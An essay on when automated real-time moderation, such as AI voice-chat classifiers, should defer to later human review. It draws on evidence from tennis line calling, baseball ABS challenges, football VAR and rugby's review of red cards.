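# When real-time automated judgments should defer to delayed human review

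## Live decisions, later review, and what sport can show

Some automated systems judge people's actions as they happen. Programs on gaming platforms monitor voice chat and warn or mute speakers, and camera systems at tennis tournaments call a ball out as it lands. A person can often review the same event later, with a recording and more time, and may reach a different answer. The system's designers have to decide in advance which judgments are final, which stand until a person reviews them, and which take effect only after review. Sports officials have worked under such arrangements for years, in front of crowds and with the results on record, so their experience is a natural source of evidence.

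### Two seconds in a voice chat

In a building game where every player owns a house, one player might tell another over voice chat, "I know where your house is. I'm coming tonight." An AI moderator that classifies speech as it arrives scores the sentence as a probable threat and has two seconds to respond. The speaker may be threatening a stranger whose real address he has found, or he may be planning to raid the other player's house in the game. His tone, his history with the other player and the previous minute of talk would help distinguish the two, but the moderator has little time to consider them.

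The program can do one of four things:

1. Act finally. It mutes the speaker and closes the case.
2. Act provisionally and ask for review. It mutes the speaker for now and sends the clip to a person, who confirms the mute or lifts it.
3. Leave things alone and ask for review. The two players keep talking while the clip joins the review queue, the list of cases waiting for a human reviewer.
4. Do nothing. The conversation goes on and nobody looks at it again.

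The first decision is the program's immediate judgment. The delayed review is a person's later look at the same case, usually with more evidence. The interim action is whatever the system does between the two. A system defers if it leaves the final decision to the reviewer, even if it acts in the meantime. For example, a system that mutes a speaker until a person has heard the clip defers just as much as one that lets him keep talking.

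If the player meant the virtual house, muting him is a false alarm, because he did nothing wrong. The program makes the opposite error, a miss, if it lets him continue when he meant the real house. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) gives rates for both errors in a model that Roblox, a gaming platform with a young audience, has released for anyone to use. At a setting where the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless speech, it catches 61% of violations and misses the other 39%.

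Because most speech is harmless, even a one percent false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose, for illustration, that one clip in a thousand breaks the rules. Out of 100,000 clips, the model would catch 61 of the 100 violations and flag 999 of the 99,900 innocent clips, so about 16 of every 17 flags would be false alarms. An operator can require a higher score before muting anyone, but the model would then miss more violations. With numbers like these, muting someone because of a single flag, with no later review, would be hard to defend.

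Existing systems mix the options. Roblox can block a text message before anyone reads it, but Roblox (2025) concedes that it cannot do this with voice. Its classifier responds within 15 seconds, after the listener has already heard the words, and the speaker gets an on-screen warning with a chance to appeal. Speakers who repeatedly violate the rules can lose access to voice chat. This approach is somewhere between final and provisional action, because the penalty stands unless the speaker objects. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes two separate models, one to detect the violation and another to choose the consequence. The separation is useful because there can be good reason to act even when it is uncertain whether someone made a threat.

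The moderation tool in the Call of Duty games analyses emotion, volume and apparent intention as well as the transcript, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025). Even so, two of Roblox's voice safety staff acknowledged in PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines* that people are sometimes better at the job. Interim action can also affect players who broke no rule, since closing a server ends the game for everyone on it. Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026) reports that a newer Roblox system, which analyses whole scenes of play, shuts down around 5,000 servers a day.

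### Three arrangements in sport

In most top-level tennis, cameras and software make every line call immediately, and people are the fallback. The sport's international federation, the ITF (2025), calls this live electronic line calling, and it uses no line judges on court. In an older system, line judges make the calls and players can ask for an electronic check. The men's tour, the ATP (2023), chose the live system for all its events from 2025, and the All England Club brought it to Wimbledon the same year. The French Open has kept its line judges, as Sky Sports reported in *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*.

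A review official in a booth monitors the live system. If it fails, ITF procedure requires the match to stop, and the supervisor may then bring in line judges, move the match to another court or have the chair umpire call every line. These steps depend on somebody noticing the failure, which at Wimbledon in 2025 happened only after a ball had landed clearly long. The system also needs a human operator. *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024), a guide from the LTA, British tennis's governing body, notes that the operator has to select the right service box and start the tracking before each serve, and that a quick underarm serve can catch the operator unprepared.

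Baseball reverses these roles. The umpire behind the plate calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and a machine checks the call only on request. Major League Baseball introduced this Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS, in 2026. A challenge is a request for review from someone the decision affects. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may make one, and a team that gets two challenges wrong cannot make another until extra innings. Camera tracking settles the calls that are challenged, but a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it.

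In football, a human referee decides at once, and a human video assistant referee (VAR) with access to the match footage checks the decision. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the board that makes the laws of the game, requires the referee to decide as if there were no VAR. Letting play continue counts as a decision. The referee may not leave the decision to the video, because IFAB expects that habit to lead to weak officiating, too many reviews and serious trouble whenever the technology fails.

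The VAR may help only with certain decisions: goals, penalties, red cards, cards shown to the wrong player and, where a competition opts in, some corner kicks. The referee's ruling stands unless the footage reveals a "clear and obvious error". That phrase is football's standard of review, which is to say how sure the reviewer must be that the first decision was wrong before reversing it. (For an incident that every official missed, the test is whether the omission was serious.)

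The VAR first checks the footage of every potential goal, penalty and direct red card, without waiting to be asked. If there is no clear error, the VAR usually does not contact the referee. IFAB calls this a silent check. Spectators may never know about it, so counting the referee's trips to the monitor badly understates how many decisions were checked.

If the check suggests a clear error, the VAR tells the referee, who alone can open a review. For factual questions, such as whether an attacker was offside, the referee usually accepts the VAR's information and rules without seeing the replay. For judgment calls, such as the force of a tackle, the referee watches the incident on a monitor beside the pitch. The referee makes the final decision in both cases. IFAB sets no time limit on reviews because it considers accuracy more important than speed. But once play has stopped and restarted,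 the referee can review an earlier incident only for mistaken identity or for serious misconduct such as violence or spitting.

The list of reviewable decisions can matter as much as the quality of the review. In February 2026 a Juventus player was sent off for a second yellow card after minimal contact with an Inter Milan opponent, who exaggerated it. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026) recount in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* that the video officials could not intervene because the protocol did not cover second yellow cards. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) extended the protocol to clearly incorrect second yellow cards. STV News reported that people at the meeting that extended VAR's reach also heard about a two-year review of its future, since some supporters think it has already expanded well beyond obvious mistakes.

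### When the machine goes first

Most of the evidence from officiating concerns human decisions that another person or a machine corrected later. With an AI moderator, the machine decides first and a person reviews the decision. The machine also decides first in live line calling, but the officials are there mainly for breakdowns and do not judge each call again, so it offers little evidence on how well people review a machine's decisions.

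The accuracy gains from VAR do not transfer to the review of voice clips, because they measure how much better officials do with several replays than a running referee does with one view. Someone reviewing a voice clip may have the same recording the classifier had, so any advantage has to come from context or a better grasp of what people mean. The errors are also likely to differ. A referee who misses a foul because a defender blocked the view can still get the next one right, whereas a classifier that misreads a piece of slang may misread it in thousands of conversations on the same evening. Reviewers face different pressures too. A video assistant referee has to tell a colleague that he is wrong, but with a software flag the more familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

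The lessons from sport that carry over are those that apply whether a person or a program makes the first decision. A correction is most useful while it can still change the outcome. Football's rules reflect this by ruling out most reviews once play restarts, and a moderator who lifts a mute after the game has ended corrects the record too late to help the player. IFAB's ban on "no decision" also carries over. A review queue can back up overnight, and the people in the conversation live with the program's first action until somebody reaches the clip, so that action has to be tolerable on its own. Baseball's unchallenged pitches show why evidence from reviews needs caution, since reviews reveal errors only among the cases that reach a reviewer.

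Sport also helps show which disputes a second look can settle. Karanasios and colleagues argue that technology helps with factual questions, such as whether the ball crossed the goal line, but that fouls and handballs raise questions about how to apply the rules, on which even the best-informed experts often disagree. Referees differ in how much contact they allow, and FIFA's head of referees, Pierluigi Collina, accepts that the VAR has to adjust to the referee's standard in each match. Deciding whether a sentence about a house is a threat also involves judging how a rule applies, so the arguments over VAR are a much better guide to voice moderation than the impressive record of ball tracking.

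### How good a test sport is

Sport is a useful test largely because outsiders can check the answer. Wimbledon's line-calling system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, or about 25 per court, according to RNZ (2025). The rules behind the factual calls are exact. Baseball's ABS strike zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's measured height, or about 19 to 38 inches above the ground for a player six feet tall. ITF's *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026) provide for outside evaluation of line-calling systems, with bronze, silver and gold grades. Baseball publishes a running count of challenges and their results. Decisions also have deadlines. Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026) requires a player's request, the umpire's verification and the return to play to fit into the 25 seconds between points, unless the umpire allows longer.

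Voice moderation has no measurable standard like baseball's strike zone. Roblox tests its policies by sending the same examples to several people, and takes agreement of 80% or more as a sign that moderators can apply a policy consistently. That is a reasonable threshold for rules about speech, but it means some of the machine's decisions will be reversed because of which moderator reviewed them, even though the machine made no error.

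Voice platforms make far more automated judgments than sports do. Roblox carried 1.1 million hours of voice a day in 2025, and at peak its classifier handled 8,300 requests a second with a false positive rate of 1%. If nearly all of that speech was harmless, the classifier was producing about 80 wrong flags a second at peak. At that rate, it would take about 15 seconds to produce as many wrong flags as the 1,228 challenges listed on baseball's dashboard early in the 2026 season. Football can check every potential penalty because a match contains few of them, but a voice platform has too many flags for people to review each one, so it has to be far more selective about what its reviewers hear.

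Review can also invade people's privacy. Professional athletes perform in public, so they lose nothing from a silent check that finds nothing. Two friends in a voice chat expect some privacy, and a stranger who listens to their conversation intrudes on it even if the stranger clears them both. Errors are also harder to discover in voice chat. A tennis player who suffers from a bad call sees it and protests within seconds, which is how many errors come to light. Speakers may never find out that their clip was queued for review, so they can't object, and when the program misses a threat, the company may hear of it only if the victim reports it.

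In a 2025 Wimbledon quarter-final, the automated system called "fault" on a shot that had landed in, and the players replayed the point. The remedy was imperfect, because the player who had been winning the rally had to start again, but it put them back on level terms. A later reviewer can't do as much for someone who has already heard a stranger threaten to come to their house, or for someone muted by mistake while his friends finished the game.

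## Checking that a slower review is more accurate

A late correction helps the people involved less than an early one, so a designer who adds a delay needs evidence that the later decision will be better. Football has a large body of such evidence. IFAB ran two years of live trials before adding video review to the laws of the game, and appointed KU Leuven, a Belgian university, to analyse the results.

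### What the football trials measured

*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. Video officials checked 9,732 incidents that might have changed a match, about 4.4 per match. About one in twelve of those checks (795) led to a review. Referees' first decisions were right 92.1% of the time, and their final decisions 98.3%.

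The six-point rise in accuracy cut the share of wrong decisions from 7.9% to 1.7%, removing nearly four-fifths of the errors. If those percentages cover all the checked incidents, officials corrected about 600 mistakes, or one every three or four matches. That fits an earlier KU Leuven analysis of 804 matches, in which officials overturned a clear error in every third game and accuracy rose from 93% to 98.9% (RTÉ, 2018). FIFA's *VAR discussed at IFAB media briefing* (2018) reported 98.8% accuracy after review, across the 972 matches counted by March 2018. These counts very likely share many of the same matches, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the matches were separate.

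Someone also had to decide which decisions were correct. IFAB's *Video Assistant Referees (VARs)* (2017), the handbook for the trials, describes how this would be done. Each competition appointed a project manager, who had to upload clips of every check and review within 72 hours and answer a survey about each one. Experts chosen by IFAB were to agree on a reference decision for a selection of "grey zone" clips. The experts therefore worked from much the same footage as the video officials, so misleading footage could easily lead both groups to the same mistake. IFAB also helped to pay for the 2021 study, although the handbook provided for two outside universities to validate the results.

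The Scottish FA's *VAR Independent Review Panel (IRP) Mid-Season Update* offers a partial check. The association's own refereeing department judged 89.3% of on-field decisions correct, and 97.6% after VAR intervened, which leaves about 19 errors in the 785 incidents checked. A separate panel of former players, managers and coaches counted 16 incidents that still ended wrongly. The panel looked only at incidents that it asked for or that others submitted, but its count was close to the department's.

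The 2021 study has a more serious limit for anyone designing a different kind of review. It compares the first and final decisions on the same incidents, and no referee in it got extra time without a replay or a colleague's opinion without footage. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the extra camera angles, the extra time and the second official.

The starting figure of 92.1% may also be lower than it would be without VAR. IFAB lets an assistant referee delay the flag when a player is about to score, and an official who expects the video to catch a mistake may take less care to avoid one. Errors that happen only because VAR is available make the review look more useful than it is.

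The gain also does not extend to decisions that nobody reviews. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantages* compares 1,838 Turkish league matches played with and without VAR. Home teams took 59.5% of the points without it and 59.8% with it, and away teams still received more yellow cards and conceded more penalties. The paper's explanation is that VAR corrects only clear errors in a few kinds of decision, while the referee's many smaller decisions still favour the home side. However, a German study it cites found that home advantage disappeared after VAR was introduced, so the question is open.

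Results can also depend on the reviewer. Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* that younger, less experienced and lower-ranked video referees in the Netherlands recommended more reviews. Accuracy measured in one group of reviewers is a poor predictor of accuracy in another group.

### What a minute of delay buys

Review times vary more with the type of question than with the sport.

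| Review | What it has to settle | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Football: VAR check | Whether there may be a clear error | 22 seconds (median) |
| Football: review on the VAR's information alone | Mostly facts, such as offside | 15 seconds (median) |
| Football: review at the monitor | Mostly judgments, such as the force of a tackle | 62 seconds (median) |
| Baseball: ABS challenge, spring 2025 test | Whether the pitch was a strike | 13.8 seconds (average) |
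| Baseball: ABS challenge, early 2026 season | Whether the pitch was a strike | 15 to 20 seconds (press estimate) |

The football times come from the 2021 study. In the earlier analysis of 804 matches, the median times were 39 seconds without the monitor and 70 seconds with it, so officials may have become faster with practice. The estimate for 2026 comes from CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026).

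If each of football's 795 reviews took the median time, they lasted a little over ten hours in total and corrected about 600 errors, or roughly one per minute of delay. The true rate is probably lower, because a few very long reviews would raise the total without changing the median. If we also count the time video officials spent on all 9,732 checks, each correction took about seven minutes of work. Most of that work did not delay play, because the officials did it during ordinary breaks.

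Baseball corrects more calls per minute of review. Over the whole 2026 season, the system overturned 54% of challenged calls, according to TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026). At 13.8 seconds each, a hundred challenges would take 23 minutes and correct 54 calls, or more than two per minute. Even at 20 seconds each, the rate would be about 1.6. This calculation assumes the tracking system is correct, and the comparison counts a pitch in a one-sided game the same as a penalty in a cup final. A designer should weight errors by the harm they do before comparing rates.

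Reviews may also delay an activity by more than the time they take. Three weeks into the 2026 season, CBS Sports put the average game at two hours and 42 minutes, up from between 2:36 and 2:39 in the three previous years. Five challenges of 20 seconds would account for less than two minutes of the increase. Batters were also swinging less often, perhaps because the new system had made them more attentive to the strike zone. Timing the whole activity with and without review is safer than timing the reviews alone.

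Sometimes a slower review does not settle the question. Baseball teams can also challenge other calls, which officials then check on video. Fox Sports' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls* reports that teams made 1,261 such challenges in one season. Officials overturned 633 calls and confirmed 240. In the remaining 388 cases, almost a third, the evidence was not good enough to overturn or confirm the call, so the original call stood.

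### Questions of fact

A review can help most when a camera had a clear view and the first official did not. Offside is a good example, because the assistant referee has to compare the positions of two players at the instant a third kicks the ball. At the 2002 World Cup, long before video review, 26.2% of offside decisions were wrong or missed, according to figures cited in *Cognitive processing characteristics of the advantage of assistant referee offside decision-making*.

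Judgments made from video can also be wrong. Researchers at the University of Bath filmed a pass while motion-capture cameras recorded the true positions of the ball and players, then asked viewers to pick the moment of the kick. On average, viewers picked a moment 132 milliseconds too late, according to The Independent's *Scientists explain why VAR is so controversial in football*. A player running at seven metres a second covers more than 90 centimetres in that time. Viewers did better with certain camera angles and with guide lines on the screen. *A Step to VAR* (2020) adds that the limited resolution of television pictures and human sight can make judged positions wrong by several centimetres. The Bath researchers concluded that VAR is useful against obvious mistakes but too imprecise to get every close call right.

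Errors like these can at least be measured, and better instruments can reduce them. Karanasios and colleagues describe how FIFA defended an England goal at the 2026 World Cup by pointing to a contact sensor attached to the ball, which had apparently hit an overhead cable. People still argued about the goal, but the dispute was over something a sensor could detect.

No sensor can detect recklessness, and judgments of that kind took up most of football's review time. In the 2021 study, two-thirds of reviews went to the monitor, and based on median review times, these account for almost nine-tenths of the total time. Some of that time had another purpose, because under the 2017 handbook, referees could also use the monitor to help control the match or to "sell" a decision. That may be worthwhile, but it does not make the decision more accurate.

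### Two experiments with slow motion

Two groups of researchers tested whether professional officials judge a tackle better when they see it in more detail.

Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) recruited 88 elite referees from five European countries for *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*. Each referee watched 60 tackles from international matches, 30 at normal speed and 30 at quarter speed. Half the referees saw a given tackle at normal speed, and the other half saw it at quarter speed. Each clip played once, for about three seconds at normal speed or twelve in slow motion, and the referee then had ten seconds to choose no card, a yellow card or a red card.

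Two former international referees judged the clips separately to produce the reference answers. They could watch at both speeds as often as they liked, and they settled their disagreements with the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's governing body. They gave 36 yellow cards, 18 red cards and no card for the other six tackles.

The referees matched the panel on 61% of clips at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they punished players more severely in slow motion. The researchers estimated this effect with an ordinal regression, a statistical model for answers that run from mild to severe. The coefficient for slow motion was 0.90 in log odds, so slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe answer by e^0.90, or about 2.5.

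The fitted model shows how this could happen with so little change in accuracy. Slow motion made referees more likely to give a red card, whether or not the tackle deserved one. For an average referee and an average tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, the estimated chance of a red card is about 6% at normal speed and 13% in slow motion. For a tackle that the panel thought deserved a red card, the chance rises from about 41% to 63%.

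Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, tested 80 of the 100 officials who cover the top two English divisions. Breivik worked for the body that provides those officials. The test used 60 incidents from foreign leagues so that the officials would not recognise them. The referees on the field had treated 20 as simple fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences.

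Each official saw every incident twice in a row before answering. The two viewings were both at normal speed, both at quarter speed, or one of each in either order. Half the officials had a wide view and half had a close one. All of them rated how heavy the contact was, said whether it was deliberate and chose a punishment.

Participants judged yellow-card incidents more leniently in slow motion and red-card incidents more harshly, which widened the gap between the two. They called 53.8% of incidents deliberate after two slow viewings and 56.3% after two at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of the speeds made little difference, except that contact seemed heavier when the slow version came first. The punishments they chose matched those of a panel of senior referees 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed.

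The two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, slow motion did not detectably improve officials' agreement with a panel, but it made them harsher on the worst offences. The results differ for moderately serious offences, possibly for several reasons. Mather and Breivik sorted incidents by the on-field referee's decision, whereas Spitz, Moors and colleagues used a panel's later verdict, so "yellow-card incident" meant different things in the two studies. The English officials also saw every incident twice, and most of them were assistant referees.

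The clips also differed in a way that I would put first on any list of suspects if the experiments were repeated.

In the 2018 experiment, both versions showed the same action, so slowing the clip also gave referees four times as long to look at it. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their slow version showed the moment of contact in detail but lost context, because it cut much of the build-up and aftermath.

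Slow motion could distort a judgment of intent by making the player seem to have had longer to think. Spitz, Moors and colleagues took this explanation from an experiment by Caruso, Burns and Converse, who showed people security footage of a shooting during an attempted robbery. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were four times higher among mock juries that saw only the slow version. Mather and Breivik asked about intent directly and found no such effect, but they tested trained officials and caution that television pundits and supporters might respond differently.

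The researchers also gave opposite advice. Spitz, Moors and colleagues wanted referees to judge the force and intent of a tackle only at normal speed, while Mather and Breivik thought football could relax its limits on slow motion. The handbook's rule was generally to use slow motion only to find the point of contact, and normal speed to judge intensity or whether a handball was deliberate. That still seems the better policy, because neither experiment found that slow motion made punishments more accurate, and one found that it made them harsher.

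In both experiments, elite officials with replays matched expert panels on only 55% to 63% of incidents, compared with football's 98.3%. The football trials included many easy decisions, and the VAR checked only whether the referee was clearly wrong, so debatable decisions stood, whereas the experiments used hard cases and required the exact punishment. Earlier work that Spitz, Moors and colleagues describe found the same difference within a single task. Slow motion helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, especially at crowded corner kicks, but did not help them choose the card.

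### Testing a reviewer against a model

A review can improve a decision by adding information, time or context. The football evidence gives no reason to think that a reviewer helps merely by being human, because a human also made the first decision.

In the case of the player who said he knew where another player's house was, new information might be a report from the listener or a record showing that the two had exchanged real addresses. More time would let the reviewer replay a muffled word. Context would include knowing that every player owns a house in the game. A Western University article on the 2026 World Cup (2026) argues that referees should interpret a replay in light of the surrounding play and the sport's shared norms. A moderator likewise needs the surrounding conversation.

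The program could use the extra evidence too. It could wait for another minute of talk and score the conversation again, with no person involved. A fair test therefore has to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the judge, which takes four sets of decisions on the same clips:

- the model, with only what it had at the time;
- the model again, with the later conversation and the players' history;
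- a person, with only what the model had at the time;
- a person, with the fuller record.

If the model and the person both improve with the fuller record and end up equally accurate, the operator needs the delay but may not need the person. If the person does better than the model on the same record, human review adds accuracy. If people do no better than the model on the bare clip, sending them bare clips wastes their time. The operator can also test whether more time helps by giving some reviewers ten seconds and others as long as they want.

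The reference answers should come from a separate panel that has all the evidence and has not seen the model's decision or the reviewers'. Panel members should judge alone before they confer, as the two former referees did in 2018, and the operator should keep their first answers. If the panel splits evenly on a clip, the operator should count that clip separately, because no reviewer can be shown to be right. It also helps to separate questions of fact, such as whether the speaker said "house" or "horse", from questions of judgment, such as whether he meant a threat, because a reviewer may be much better than the model at one kind and no better at the other.

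A simple random sample will not work for rare offences. If one clip in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no violations. The operator should instead sample separately from clips the model scored high, medium and low, then weight the results to match the real traffic. With 400 clips of one kind and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way. That is small enough to detect a gain as large as football's, but the test could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

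Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the type of error, as it did in the 2018 experiment. Suppose a test uses 100 harmless clips and 100 threats. The model flags 10 of the harmless clips and misses 20 threats, while the reviewers flag 25 harmless clips and miss 5 threats. Both are right 85% of the time, but the reviewers would punish 15 more innocent speakers.

How a clip is played may also matter. The football experiments used silent or video-based judgments of tackles, so they don't show whether hearing a remark five times in isolation makes it sound more deliberate. An operator can test this by playing some reviewers the isolated remark on repeat and others the whole exchange once at normal speed, then comparing how severely the two groups respond. The overall comparison between human review and the model's judgments needs repeating whenever the operator changes the model, because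 reviewers who corrected many of the old model's mistakes may find few to correct in the new one.

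## Choosing what happens before the human answers

Even if tests show that human reviewers are more accurate than the model, the system has to do something until their answers arrive. The right choice depends on how soon harm would occur and whether each possible mistake is reversible.

### How soon, and how reversible

The system needs an interim action only when harm would occur before the reviewer answers. If reviewers usually answer within ten minutes and the harm is hours away, the system can wait for them.

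One remark may lead to several harms at different times. If a stranger tells a player "I'm coming to your house", the player may be frightened immediately, and no interim action can prevent that. The stranger could make more threats within seconds, and a mute would stop those. Any visit to the player's real house is probably hours away, so a human reviewer has time to listen to the clip before anyone calls the police.

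If harm would occur before the review, the operator should compare how much harm would remain after correcting a wrong decision to act or a wrong decision to wait. Reversing an action may restore very little. An administrator can reopen a suspended account with one click, but that does not return the week's income lost by a streamer who earns a living from it.

The table below applies both tests to six things an AI system might do. The entries are judgments about typical cases and can change with the setting.

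| Action | How soon the harm may come | What remains after wrongly acting | What remains after wrongly waiting | Reasonable step until a person answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a message | Seconds | A late message | The recipient has read it | Hold it for a few minutes and tell the sender |
| Mute a speaker | Seconds | Missed conversation, some embarrassment | Listeners have heard more abuse | Mute briefly, if possible only for the person targeted |
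| End a conversation | Seconds to minutes | A group that may not meet again, or a distressed person left alone | More abuse or manipulation | Separate the people involved and keep the conversation open for the others |
| Suspend an account | Minutes to days | Lost income and contacts | New victims | Block the risky feature, such as messages to strangers |
| Alert a family member | Minutes to days | A secret that nobody can take back | A person in danger without help | Offer help in the conversation and get an urgent human decision |
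| Call the police | Minutes to hours | Officers at the door, fear, perhaps injury | Injury or death | Pass the case at once to a person on duty |

Holding a message is usually the easiest of these options to defend, because a false alarm delays a harmless message by a few minutes, but a harmful message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Still, delaying a message could be dangerous if it warns a relative to stay away from the house.

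The last two rows are much harder. A teenager who tells a chatbot about violence at home may be in more danger if the system alerts the parent responsible, but may also be in danger if nobody is told. Neither mistake can be undone, so no interim action removes the problem. The operator has to get a human answer faster by keeping staff on duty who have the authority to decide. For most of the other actions, a milder step can protect people for about as long as a review takes.

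### Rugby's temporary removal

Rugby union already uses a temporary penalty to allow time for a review. A yellow card removes a player for ten minutes, and his team plays one short. A red card ends his match. If it is a 20-minute red card, his team can send on a replacement after 20 minutes of play. If it is permanent, the team stays one short until the end. *Global Law Trial* (2025), from the sport's governing body, World Rugby, reserved the permanent card for "intentional and highly dangerous actions". After the trial, the 20-minute card became full law in elite rugby on 1 July 2026, according to World Rugby's *2026-07 Law updates* (2026).

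The off-field review, which commentators call the bunker, works as follows in World Rugby's *Implementation of the 20minute red card replacement in elite rugby* (2025):

1. The referee, the assistant referees and the television match official look at replays of the foul. If a few replays make a permanent red card clearly right, the referee shows it on the field and there is no off-field review.
2. If they agree that the foul deserves at least a yellow card, the referee may show one and cross his arms above his head, the signal for a review. The player leaves the field and the match goes on.
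3. A separate foul play review officer has up to eight minutes to study all the available footage.
4. The officer advises the referee to keep the yellow card or upgrade it to a 20-minute red. After a yellow, the player can return when his ten minutes are up. After an upgrade he cannot return, but his team can replace him 20 minutes after the original incident.
5. After the match, an independent disciplinary committee can rescind a red card.

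The first upgrade came in 2023 in Super Rugby Pacific, a southern-hemisphere competition that tried the system early. The 42's *The first-ever 'upgraded' red card was shown in Super Rugby Pacific* describes how the referee watched two replays in under 30 seconds, saw clear contact with an opponent's head, and showed Tevita Mafileo of the Hurricanes a yellow card. The card was upgraded to red seven minutes later. Mafileo, sitting at the side of the pitch, seemed unsure whether his match was over. In two other early reviews the yellow card stood, once after only four minutes.

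Two details of the timing are worth copying. The eight-minute limit is shorter than the ten-minute penalty, so an on-time answer reaches the referee before the player is due back. The 20 minutes run from the original incident, so a slow review does not lengthen the team's punishment.

The officials also already think the player deserves the interim action. They agree on a yellow card before he leaves the field, and the reviewer decides only whether to punish him further. If they are right about the yellow, he loses nothing by waiting for the review.

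A rugby player wrongly shown a yellow card has no remedy during the match. The review officer can keep or upgrade the card but cannot cancel it, so a player whose tackle was legal still misses ten minutes, an eighth of the match, while his team plays with 14 players instead of 15. Any points it concedes in that time still count. A columnist for SuperSport, a South African broadcaster, also mentions the shame of walking to the sideline.

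An AI moderator should not copy rugby's rule that a reviewer can confirm or increase a punishment but never lift it. Rugby's officials have at least looked at replays together before they remove anyone. In the earlier illustration with Roblox's published error rates, about 16 of every 17 flagged speakers had done nothing wrong, so a reviewer who could not lift punishments would be useless to most of them.

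### Three red cards that did not last

In November 2025, disciplinary committees rescinded the red cards of three international players, a record for one month according to The 42. All three committees concluded that the player deserved no more than a yellow card.

| Player | What the referee did | What the review officer did | Effect of the red card on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadhg Beirne, Ireland | Yellow card, sent for review | Upgraded it to a 20-minute red | Beirne could not return, and Ireland played 20 minutes one short |
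| Harry Hockings, Japan | Yellow card, sent for review | Upgraded it to red | Almost none, as the tackle came in the 80th minute |
| Franco Mostert, South Africa | Permanent red card on the field | Nothing, as there was no off-field review | South Africa stayed one short for the rest of the match |

Beirne's case shows how little a late correction can restore. The referee showed him a yellow card in the third minute against New Zealand, according to BBC's *Ireland's Beirne cleared as red card rescinded*. The review officer upgraded it to red because he saw a high degree of danger and no attempt at a legal tackle. Three days later the committee agreed that Beirne had committed a foul but decided it did not warrant a red card.

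With a yellow card, Beirne would have been back by about the 13th minute. Instead, he missed more than an hour that the committee thought he should have been free to play, and Ireland were a player short for ten extra minutes. Ireland lost 26–13, but the SuperSport columnist recalled that they had led while they were short, so the red card may not have changed the result. The committee could only make Beirne available for the next match, because this one was over.

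The later hearing gave Hockings most of what he needed. His match was nearly over when he made the tackle, and the main thing at stake was a suspension, which the committee prevented. The value of a second review therefore depends on which consequences are still to come when the reviewers decide.

If the committees were right, the referees had given Beirne and Hockings the correct card, and the bunker's review officers, with more time and more footage, replaced it with the wrong one. The Irish Times' *Tadhg Beirne has red card for Beauden Barrett tackle rescinded* (2025) complained that the "junior" member of the officiating team had become the final judge. According to The 42, less experienced officials tend to fill the reviewer's role because the leading referees are busy with other internationals. The research on football also found that less experienced Dutch video referees intervened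 more often. A platform that puts its newest moderators on the review queue may be making the same mistake.

The committees had more time and evidence than anyone making decisions on the day. A hearing could take a couple of hours, according to a RugbyPass account of the older disciplinary process, and the panel saw the match officials' reports and the player's submissions as well as the clips. Since mid-2025, red cards have gone first to a panel of one legally qualified officer and two experienced rugby people, which meets soon after the final whistle.

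Even so, the committees were not necessarily right. All three disagreements were largely about how dangerous a tackle was. New Zealand's Beauden Barrett, whom Beirne had hit, praised Beirne's control, and Italy's Paolo Garbisi told the hearing that he had played the remaining 70 minutes after Mostert's tackle without any problem. But the lack of an injury is weak evidence of how dangerous a tackle was, since the same collision a few centimetres higher might have caused one. The SuperSport columnist thought Mostert deserved no card.

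Mostert's case is the best argument against letting an official skip the review because the answer looks obvious. His penalty was the heaviest of the three and the only one that no review officer examined. A yellow card would have removed him from the field just as quickly, so making the red card permanent added no safety in the first ten minutes after the decision. South Africa then played with 14 men for about an hour longer than the committee thought they should have.

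The rules partly explain the hurry. The review officer cannot recommend a permanent red card, so a referee who sends a foul to the bunker gives up the option of the heaviest penalty. A week before Mostert's match, Angus Gardner had been leaning towards a yellow card and a review for another South African, Lood de Jager, who had hit a French player's head. His assistants urged him to look again, and he gave a permanent red. South Africa failed to overturn that card. In a system where the reviewer could impose any penalty, the first official would not have to choose between a severe punishment and a careful review.

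World Rugby's guideline also covers competitions that cannot provide the full arrangement. If there is no separate review officer, the television match official can do the job, but should have extra help to keep up with their ordinary work. If the staff or technology are inadequate, the officials make every decision on the field. This is sensible because a review with nobody to do it can leave a player, or a muted speaker, waiting indefinitely.

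### Football's delayed flag

In rugby, the player leaves the field while the review is pending. Football officials often let play continue after a possible offside, because they can disallow a goal after review but can't restore an attack they stopped by mistake.

When an assistant referee suspects that an attacker is offside, raising the flag stops the attack. If the flag was wrong, the referee cannot recreate the attack. If the assistant keeps the flag down and the attacker scores from an offside position, the VAR can check the replay and the referee can cancel the goal. In Adomonline's *Club World Cup officials must be ‘braver’*, a republished BBC report, FIFA's head of referees, Collina, says that raising the flag "kills everything", including any chance of help from the VAR.

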